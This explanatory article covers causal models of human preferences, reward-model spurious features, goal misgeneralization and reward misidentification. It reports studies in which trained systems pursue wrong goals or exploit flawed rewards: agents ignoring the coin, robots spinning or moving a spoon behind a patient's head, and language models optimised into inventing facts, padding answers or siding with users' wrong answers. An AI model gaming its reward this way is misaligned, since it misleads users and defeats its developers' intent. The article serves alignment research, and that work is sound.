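# Causal models of human preferences: how to build them and whether they make AI alignment robust

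## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A causal model of human preferences formally describes which features of an outcome make a person prefer it. A purely statistical model records only which features tend to be present when the person is pleased. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because many AI systems learn what people want from the choices people make. Such a system can learn to pursue a feature that merely accompanies what people want, and it then performs well only as long as the two occur together. Some researchers hope that an explicit causal model would help a system distinguish what people want from what merely accompanies it.

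### Learning preferences from comparisons

Developers cannot write out everything people want from an AI system, so they collect judgements and train the system on those. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, lists ranking, comparison and reinforcement learning among the methods. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, using feedback from people or other AI systems. IEAI also cautions that people's actions do not reliably show what they want.

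In the comparison method a person sees two outputs, say two answers to one question, and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which scores any output by how much people would prefer it. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

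P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train an AI system towards outputs that score highly.

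The formula does not include the reason for a choice. If longer answers win most comparisons, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict those choices well, whether or not anybody cares about length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a paper that treats reward modelling as a causal problem, likewise argues that common practice often overlooks why people prefer certain outputs and how preferences vary between users and situations.

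### Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which people use the model. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain why it causes problems. Training selects one of many possible functions because it scores well on the training data, but another function can also score well there and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training selects depends partly on chance, such as the random values from which training starts, and partly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

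A shift often just makes a system incompetent. Goal misgeneralization is a more specific failure, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game.

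In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training, going right and going for the coin earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

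Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and, as a check, made the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin at the far right earned nearly the same reward as before, so they had probably collected coins only by bumping into them on the way.

Varying the coin's position during training helped the agents much more than varying the terrain. The game generates its levels automatically, and Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of nearly 100 million. The terrain differed between levels, but the coin was always at the end, and the agents still pursued the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal far less often. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it.

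The two groups define the concept slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour in the new setting looks goal-directed and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task there, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Both groups consider competent pursuit of a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about far worse states than a confused one. It is less clear how often the failure occurs in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display it, so the examples are little guide to its frequency. The problem is still under discussion, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both papers.

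This kind of error can occur at two stages of learning from comparisons. A reward model may learn the wrong thing from honest comparisons, and a system trained against a good reward model may still learn the wrong thing from its scores. A causal model of preferences is mainly relevant to the first stage.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of variables and a function for each one, called a mechanism. The mechanism sets the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. An SCM predicts both what an observer will see and what will happen if someone intervenes, and these predictions can differ a good deal.

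An invented example has three variables: whether the writer of an answer took care (C), whether the answer is long (L), and whether the reader approves (Y). Half the writers take care. Careful writers produce a long answer 90% of the time, and careless writers 10% of the time. Readers approve of 90% of careful answers and 10% of careless ones, and length does not affect their approval. A diagram of this model has arrows from C to L and from C to Y, but none from L to Y.

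In the record, readers approve of 82% of long answers and 18% of short ones. Nine in ten long answers come from careful writers, so the approval rate for long answers is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now suppose an editor makes every answer long, whoever wrote it, without touching anything else about it. This is an intervention: the editor sets the variable from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take. The notation is do(L = long). An intervention replaces the mechanism for L and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Half the writers still take care, so the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Had the editor made every answer short, the rate would also have been 50%. In general terms, with a sum over both kinds of writer:

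Observing: P(Y | L) = Σ P(Y | C) × P(C | L)

Intervening: P(Y | do(L)) = Σ P(Y | C) × P(C)

The two lines differ only in how they weight careful and careless writers. A long answer is evidence that its writer took care only if we observe the length rather than set it ourselves.

Length is a spurious feature here, meaning that it correlates with preferred outcomes in the data but does not cause the preference. Care is a confounder, a common cause of what a person is shown and what the person prefers. A reward model fitted only to lengths and approvals would reward length. A system optimised against that reward model would pad its answers, repeating the editor's intervention, and approval would not rise. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because a causal model in which readers simply like long answers produces exactly the same figures. Telling the two causal models apart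 requires either measuring care as well or changing the length of some answers and seeing how readers respond. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of the second kind.

### The proposal

Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, who has a doctorate in quantum computing from the Complutense University of Madrid, proposed learning a causal model of human preferences in three posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. LessWrong's index page *Causality* dates the posts, which appear under the username PabloAMC, to 13 November 2021, 11 January 2022 and 4 January 2023. The motive, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares*, is that people cannot specify the behaviour of an advanced AI system by hand and should not expect to write down its objectives by hand either.

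The first post, *A FLI postdoctoral grant application* (PabloAMC, 2021), was an application to the same institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It began from research on incentives, which uses causal diagrams of an AI system and its surroundings to find out whether a design encourages the system to tamper with its reward signal or manipulate the people who give it feedback. Human preferences belong in such a diagram, but nobody can observe them directly. Moreno Casares suggested giving the system a rough initial graph with one node for human preferences. The system would then refine the graph through interaction with people or from their language. Moreno Casares called the post a compilation of "half-baked research ideas" and flagged several difficulties. Observation alone does not generally reveal a causal structure, so the system would need to choose informative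 interventions. Nothing would indicate what the learned nodes stood for in the world. A preference might also be spread over several nodes, which would make the model hard to interpret.

The second post, a grant proposal to the funder Open Philanthropy, put more emphasis on causal representation learning, a set of methods that try to recover causal variables from raw data such as pixels or text. Classical causal analysis starts from variables that are already named, like care and length above. A system that receives only text has to find such variables before it can learn how they are connected. In one common design, a neural network called an encoder compresses the raw input into a small number of variables, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The causal structure connects those variables. Moreno Casares assumed that human preferences have such a structure, and asked whether a system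 could learn both its concepts and the relations among them.

A reader objected that the term "causal representation learning" covers several fairly unrelated problems, and that no data science tool can predict things without data on them. PabloAMC agreed with the second point and narrowed the claim, saying the aim was to apply causal knowledge from familiar settings to new ones where the system had not been directly trained.

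The third post, an entry for a contest on goal misgeneralization, contains the most definite version of the argument. Shah and colleagues had listed three general ways to reduce goal misgeneralization, each with its own difficulty. Moreno Casares claimed that causal models offer an advantage in each.

More diverse training data solved the problem in CoinRun, but Shah and colleagues say it is difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before people start using a system. Many features stay constant throughout training (one of their examples is the absence of a major world war), and developers may never think of varying them. Moreno Casares proposes that the system itself request human demonstrations in settings designed to separate strongly correlated features. In the invented case above, it would ask readers to compare a long careless answer with a short careful one. Such requests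 would help identify which diverse data to collect, but only for features the model already contains, so somebody would still have to think of the constant ones. Moreno Casares also accepts that no method can disentangle perfectly correlated features, and hopes that small amounts of new data will be enough to adapt the model once the correlation breaks.

Shah and colleagues also suggest maintaining uncertainty. A system could keep every function that fits the training data, for example by using an ensemble of separately trained models, and defer to a human wherever the functions disagree. This takes more computation, and a system that defers at any disagreement may defer too often, while one that takes a weighted average depends heavily on its initial weights. Moreno Casares replies that an SCM can represent uncertainty explicitly, through its noise terms and unobserved confounders, and that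 it covers interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened had something been different) as well as observations. This seems to be only a partial answer, because a noise term describes variation within one model, whereas Shah and colleagues are concerned with which of several models is right. To represent that uncertainty, a system would need several candidate SCMs, and it would still need a rule for when to ask a human.

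Their remaining suggestion is to understand inductive biases well enough to predict which goal a system will learn, and perhaps to shift those biases in favour of the intended one. Here Moreno Casares relies on transport, which means using causal knowledge from one setting to make predictions about another that differs in known ways. A learned causal structure would be robust to a shift only if the causal mechanisms stayed the same, a condition Moreno Casares states openly. In the invented case, a new group of writers who pad everything would alter the link between care and length, but care would still predict approval as well as before. If the readers' tastes changed, the mechanism behind approval would change too, and the old model would be misleading. The proposal therefore replaces a question about how neural networks generalise with an assumption about which parts of the world stay fixed.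 That assumption is easier to state and discuss, though it may be no easier to verify.

None of the three posts reports an experiment. Moreno Casares recommended starting in gridworlds (small artificial environments laid out on a grid) where every feature is observable except the human's preferences, using published cases of goal misgeneralization as tests, and leaving language for later. Other researchers have since worked on related ideas. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, for example, Hwang et al. train reward models on people's stated reasons as well as their choices.

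Moreno Casares concedes several limits. Learning causal models is hard, even when the variables are already known, and the methods may require too much computation to be practical. At the time of the posts, they did not match the best existing methods on problems without any shift. Representing everything causally looks unpromising, so the proposal applies the technique only to human preferences. A system that has learned what people prefer will not necessarily pursue it. The research might also speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safety.

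Trying the idea involves a fairly natural order of work. The first step is to find out whether an existing reward model has learned a wrong feature. If it has, the next steps are to draw a causal model of how the preference data arose, collect data that fit it, and learn which features cause the preference. Some questions will remain open however much data there is, and the model has to represent that uncertainty before anyone applies it to a new population or environment, where preferences may have changed. It makes sense to optimise a system against the model, and to audit what the system does, only after these steps. The audit results, weighed against the cost of the project, help decide whether an explicit causal model is worth building.

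## Testing whether a reward model has learned the wrong feature

In the example of the careful and careless writers, the reward model went wrong because nobody had measured care. A reward model for language receives the whole answer, so it has some information about content as well as length. It can still learn the wrong feature, because content is harder to measure than length.

### How length gets a weight

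Suppose the value people place on an answer is Y = 2C, where C is the quality of its content. The answer's length, L, has no effect on Y. C and L each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because good answers tend to be longer. The reward model receives L exactly but receives C only as X = C + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. To keep the arithmetic short, people in this example report Y directly, but the problem it illustrates also arises when they only compare answers.

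Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear prediction, picks the weights a and b that bring aX + bL as close as possible to Y. The weights have to satisfy two equations:

2a + 0.6b = 2

0.6a + b = 1.2

The numbers on the left are the variances of X and L and the covariance between them, and those on the right are their covariances with Y. The solution is a = 0.78 and b = 0.73, so length gets almost as much weight as content even though length has no causal effect. This happens because half the variance of X is noise, so length provides extra information about C. If the noise has variance v instead of 1, the weight on length is 1.2v / (0.64 + v), which is zero only when X measures content without error.

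The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so more data of the same kind would only estimate the 0.73 more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated summer days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make this error more likely, because they make the spurious link easier to detect.

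If an experimenter randomises length, so that it is no longer correlated with content, least squares gives length a weight of 0 and X a weight of 1. Dropping length from the original data also gives X a weight of 1, but the share of the variance in Y that the model explains falls from 61% to 50%. A developer who tests both versions on more data from the same source will therefore choose the one that includes length, which is the better choice as long as the relationship between length and content stays the same. On answers whose length is unrelated to their content, the version with length explains only 34% of the variance, while the version without it still explains 50%. A system optimised against the version with length also gains 0.73 points for every standard deviation of padding, which has no value to readers.

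### Reward misidentification

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. They define reward misidentification as learning a reward that predicts held-out preferences well but, when a system optimises it, leads to poor results as measured by the true reward.

They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so they could measure the failure. They took a robot that already did the task well, mixed varying amounts of random actions into its behaviour, and recorded 324 attempts. They used the true reward to pick the better attempt in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement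 learning to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) against it. They also trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The feeding robot's learned reward relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than the distance between them. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures shrink together and either one predicts the preferences. But the signed difference passes through zero at the mouth and keeps changing in the same direction behind the head, so the score kept rising, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

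The spoon's position does affect the preference in this task. The reward model used that variable but learned the wrong function of it, so removing irrelevant features didn't help. An SCM therefore needs correct mechanisms as well as a correct diagram.

Irrelevant features caused most of the poor performance in the reaching task. The inputs included joint angles and speeds, which had no bearing on the true reward, and performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed them. With all of them present, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced speeds well beyond those in the data, so even this small weight resulted in a large learned reward.

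When Tien and colleagues simulated people who sometimes choose wrongly, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained with them performed much worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others that had less training data and scored 98.5%.

Hiding a cause from the reward model also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model received no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

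Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with accurate preferences, no irrelevant features and every cause observable. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that marked each successful scratch. The reward model could in principle have learned to detect successful scratches from positions and forces, but it didn't. This is some evidence that the choice of variables matters as much as the amount of data.

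These results come from small neural networks and simulated preferences, and the failure does not always occur. In a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, reward misidentification occurred with 780 comparisons but not with 7,140 or more.

### A diagnostic procedure

The experiments suggest that a check of a reward model should first measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Low accuracy points to an ordinary problem, such as too little data. High accuracy rules out ordinary problems but doesn't show that the model has learned the right feature, since every reward model in the table passed this test.

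The next step is to optimise a policy against the reward model. The optimised policy may reach situations that the comparisons never covered, and the situations it reaches are called the policy-induced distribution. Tien and colleagues measured the effect with EPIC, a measure of how far apart two reward functions are over a chosen set of situations. In their feeding task, a developer with only the training situations would have picked the worse of two reward models. The reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from noiseless preferences in the training situations (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that arose during optimisation (0.164 against 0.130).

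Researchers can then score the optimised policy and a good reference policy under both rewards. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. This reversal shows that the problem is in the reward model. If the reference policy had also scored higher under the learned reward, the problem would have been in the optimisation, which had missed behaviour that the reward model scored highly. This happened in the running task with the largest dataset.

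The same comparison helps distinguish reward misidentification from goal misgeneralization. The reward in CoinRun would still have ranked an agent that collected the coin above one that ran past it, so improving the reward could not have prevented the failure. Reward misidentification can also appear as soon as someone optimises against the reward model, even in the environment that supplied the data, whereas goal misgeneralization appears only when the situation changes.

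The last step is to check which features most affect the score. For a robot with a few dozen inputs, researchers can calculate how much the score changes when each input changes slightly, and how widely that input varies in practice. Both matter, as the spinning arm shows. In the feeding task, the score's sensitivity to the spoon's position stayed nearly constant, whereas under a correct reward it would have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

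The procedure is worth repeating with several training runs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces small gridworld tasks, in some of which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Still water therefore predicts success in recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, but an agent can produce still water by stopping anywhere. Across five runs with different random starting values, standard methods learned the intended goal in some runs and the spurious one in others, so a single good run is weak evidence.

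### Applying the procedure to language models

No true reward is available for language, so Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the average score of two larger reward models instead. They trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by this average score and selected two with the same held-out accuracy of 79.8%, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. They then optimised small language models against each reward model.

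With both rewards on a common scale, 41–66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in the reference reward. The outcome was milder than in the robot tasks, because the reference reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept each language model close to its starting point. But the reference is also a reward model, so the estimate leaves out any spurious feature that the reference shares with the small reward models.

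The two reward models were equally accurate but had different faults. Language models optimised against the Qwen-based one invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in answer to 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95% before optimisation. Models optimised against the Llama-based one left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%.

Inspecting the features is harder with text. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would repeat the mistake of observing instead of intervening, because long answers may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model rewrite each answer to change one feature. The model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos, so *RATE* has it rewrite the result back. A long answer, for example, becomes short and then long again. The estimated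 effect of length is the score of the second rewrite minus the score of the first, and the typos are missing from both. The estimated average effect is correct if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of length.

Such an estimate describes only the reward model. A strong effect on the score doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because people may like the same feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs made by this method, using 100 pairs for each of five features. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with people in only about 15% of those pairs.

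Computer code can be judged more objectively, because running a program can show whether it works. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, gave an older public reward model pairs of solutions to the same programming problem. The model scored a short correct solution higher than a faulty one with comments 50.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the correct solution had the comments, the figure was 61.5%. Correcting the scores for length alone did not close the gap, which suggests that length was not the only cause.

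Newer reward models have similar problems. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five of them on pairs of answers in which people preferred one answer but length and formatting favoured the other. The models agreed with people on 33% of pairs on average, and the best model agreed on 51%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure ordinary accuracy.

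*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent reward models penalise long correct answers to maths questions, apparently because their developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers. A test that checks only whether a model favours length would miss this. The paper also tested five reward models on questions each had got right, adding a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases. Correcting one such fault may also strengthen another, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

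All these tests check a feature that somebody has already thought of. To find others, Wang and colleagues collected pairs of answers with nearly equal reference rewards but very different learned rewards, and had a language model describe how they differed. They then removed candidate features from the answers one at a time and scored the answers again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the learned reward unmatched by the reference reward when a Qwen model was optimised against the Qwen-based reward model, but for at most 4% under the Llama-based one. Length was associated with 14–30% of the unmatched reward, although that estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. Together, length and the features they could remove with fixed rules explained at most about half of the unmatched reward.

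## Drawing the causal model and collecting data that fit it

The tests above can reveal that a reward model relies on the wrong feature, but not which comparisons would have prevented the mistake. One claimed advantage of a causal model is that it shows which data are missing. Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge applied this idea to language models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They drew a causal graph of how a comparison comes about and used it to derive conditions under which recorded choices can predict choices nobody has made yet.

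### The causal graph of a preference judgement

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a comparison like a small medical trial. The treatment is what a person reads: a prompt X and two answers, Y and Y′. The outcome is the choice L, which is 1 if the person prefers Y and 0 if the person prefers Y′. Between treatment and outcome are two rewards, R and R′, which nobody observes. The graph has these arrows:

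X → Y and X → Y′

(X, Y) → R and (X, Y′) → R′

(R, R′) → L

The prompt influences both answers because a language model writes them in reply to it. The prompt also influences the rewards directly, since the same answer can be good for one prompt and bad for another.

Each person has a potential outcome for every possible prompt and pair of answers, written L(x; y, y′). This is the choice the person would make on reading exactly those texts. A dataset contains one of these choices per person, or at most a few, and a reward model has to predict the rest. That is a causal task, because it concerns what would happen if someone showed the person different texts. With σ for the logistic function, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

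E[L(x; y, y′)] = σ(R(x, y) − R′(x, y′))

### When recorded choices support causal predictions

Three conditions together are enough to estimate the left-hand side from a dataset.

Consistency means that the recorded choice is the potential outcome for the texts the person actually saw, written as L = L(X; Y, Y′). It would fail if, for example, the screen cut off long answers but the dataset included them in full.

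Unconfoundedness means that the texts people see are independent of the choices they would make:

L(x; y, y′) ⫫ (X, Y, Y′) for all x, y and y′

The condition concerns who judges which texts, rather than what the texts contain.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data:

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1

Under these conditions, the paper's first proposition equates the causal quantity with an ordinary average:

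E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

In the proof, overlap guarantees that some people see these texts, and unconfoundedness guarantees that those people would choose, on average, as everyone would. Consistency then lets us replace their potential choices with their recorded ones. Because the logistic function has an inverse, the data also determine the difference between the two rewards, but not the rewards themselves.

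Chatbot users usually write their own prompts and then judge the answers, which threatens unconfoundedness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Suppose, for illustration, that experts make up half of all users but write 90% of the specialised questions. Experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time, whatever the question, and other users do so 20% of the time. On specialised questions, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. If specialised questions were assigned to users at random, it would win 50%.

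A reward model fitted to these data would learn to score technical answers higher when the question is specialised, although the question doesn't affect anyone's preference here. The 74% figure stays accurate as long as the same people ask the same questions. It becomes misleading if, for example, many patients start asking specialised questions, because 80% of patients prefer the plain answer.

Expertise is a confounder in this example, and the graph needs a new variable C with arrows to both the prompt and the rewards. If the dataset includes C, a developer can estimate preferences separately for each group. Unconfoundedness and overlap then have to hold within each group:

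L(x; y, y′) ⫫ (X, Y, Y′) | C = c

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1

In the example, one specialised question in ten comes from a non-expert, and those comparisons would show the true rate of 20%. If only experts asked specialised questions, the data wouldn't show what non-experts want from the answers.

### Features instead of whole texts

Overlap can't realistically hold for whole texts, because nearly every combination of a prompt and two answers appears at most once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of latent features summarise each text. Some (Zˣ) describe the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task. Others (Zᵀ) describe the answer, usually in light of the prompt, and include factual correctness, instruction following, length and style.

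Latent sufficiency is the assumption that these features contain everything in the texts that affects the reward. If the functions gˣ and gᵀ extract the features, so that zˣ = gˣ(x) and zᵀ = gᵀ(x, y), then:

R(x, y) = R(zˣ, zᵀ)

Overlap now only has to hold for combinations of features:

0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ) < 1

With consistency and unconfoundedness as before, the second proposition follows:

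E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ]

A model can therefore predict the choice between two new answers from earlier choices between answers with the same features. In the example of the careful and careless writers, a model that leaves out care violates latent sufficiency. If the model includes care but its training data contain hardly any long careless answers, overlap is weak.

The model needs the prompt's features, even though both answers share them, because they can change how an answer's features affect its reward. A good summary, for example, is usually more concise than a good piece of creative writing, so the effect of conciseness depends on the task. The prompt's features could be left out if they only added the same constant to both rewards.

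The second proposition assumes the functions gˣ and gᵀ are known. In practice, developers have to learn them from data, and nobody can write down every feature that might matter. Developers can use the proposition to decide what sort of data to collect, but they first have to list the candidate features themselves.

### What weak overlap costs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much weak overlap harms reward models using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness, instruction-following and other qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label comparisons. They then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. The reward models received the texts but not the scores.

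They tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training data, and on shifted comparisons in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The last column below uses the paper's formula for the share of such conflicting pairs, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which applies when the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted data | Conflicting pairs in training (theoretical) |
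|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points on shifted data but only 1.7 on ordinary test data, so a developer who ran only the ordinary test would hardly notice the problem. When one answer is better on both features, any positive weights predict the same choice. Only conflicting pairs, in which each answer is better on one feature, show how much each feature matters, and these are scarce at a correlation of 0.9. Even with no correlation, accuracy was lower on shifted data than on ordinary test data, probably because conflicting pairs tend to be closer in reward and so harder to predict.

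If the correlation between the two features is below 1, their weights can still be learned separately, but a higher correlation means more comparisons are needed. For linear models, the number needed to estimate each weight with a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²). Compared with uncorrelated features, that is about 1.6 times as many at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 5 times as many at 0.9, while at a correlation of 1 no number is enough. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Extra comparisons help only if the reward model can recover both features from the text. They don't remove the bias from a badly measured feature, such as the noisy measure of content in the previous section.

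### When the user's objective follows the prompt

The other experiment studied confounding. It used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some people asked for assistance and judged how helpful the answers were, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. A person's objective therefore always matches the type of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how somebody who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed in these labels at different rates, with 30,000 comparisons in each training set.

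They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective but not the type of prompt:

- The base model takes the objective as one more input to a single network.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared set of features, without using the objective, and then scores those features with a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from the shared features. Training rewards features that make the guess difficult, in order to remove information about the type of prompt.

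The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, in which the objective and the type of prompt differ.

| Training comparisons in which objective and prompt type match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

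When objective and prompt type coincided fully, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The adversarial model did worst on these cases but best on matched ones, scoring 68.4% against the base model's 64.1%, so a developer with only matched data would have chosen it.

When mismatched comparisons made up 10% of the training data, the adversarial model's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the improvement from full randomisation. With 20%, it did better than the base model trained with 50%. A design based on the causal graph can apparently compensate for limited overlap, but it still needs some overlap in the data.

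All three models were given the objective throughout, so the failure at 100% came from missing overlap rather than a hidden confounder. Real use is harder, because developers rarely know what a user was trying to achieve. The labels for mismatched cases were also synthetic, and even the best model was wrong more than a third of the time.

### Choices for the person collecting data

The graph suggests several changes to how developers collect comparisons, each with its own cost.

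Randomising prompts breaks the link between users and what they read. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom judged answers to 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. But people then judge answers to questions they would never have asked. A patient may not be able to tell whether a specialised medical answer is good, and the choice may then reflect confusion more than preference. The Anthropic data suggest a compromise, in which the person who wrote the prompt judges most comparisons and somebody else judges a minority. Randomisation also doesn't remove correlations between qualities of the answers themselves. If truthful answers usually follow instructions too, they will do so whoever reads them.

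If developers record each user's objective, they can estimate preferences separately for each group of users who share one. They can ask for the objective directly, or infer it from the person's background or earlier conversations. Asking takes time, and inferring raises privacy concerns. People may also have several objectives, or objectives they don't report, and these can still act as confounders. The reasons people give for their preferences, which Hwang et al. use in training, can supply some of the same information. As the Anthropic data show, recording the objective helps little unless people with each objective judge each type of prompt.

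Varying one feature at a time gives the clearest evidence about that feature. A developer generates two answers that differ only in, say, whether they are formal, and attributes the choice to the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar summarise the results with the average marginal component effect, a measure from earlier work on text. For a feature k that is either present or absent, it is:

AMCE(k) = ∫ E[L(Zₖ = 1, Z′ₖ = 0, all other features = z)] m(z) dz

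This is the probability that an answer with the feature beats an otherwise identical answer without it, averaged over the other features with weights m(z) that the analyst chooses. If the effect of conciseness depends on the task, an average over mostly summaries will differ from an average over mostly stories, though both are valid.

The method depends on precise control over generated text, but a language model that rewrites one feature tends to change others, as the *RATE* experiments showed. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and ten features that can each be present or absent allow 1,024. In addition, people who see pairs that differ in a single feature never have to trade one feature off against another. A developer can still estimate the relative importance of truthfulness and brevity from how often people prefer the response with each feature, but the estimate relies heavily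 on the Bradley–Terry formula being right.

### Choosing questions that separate features

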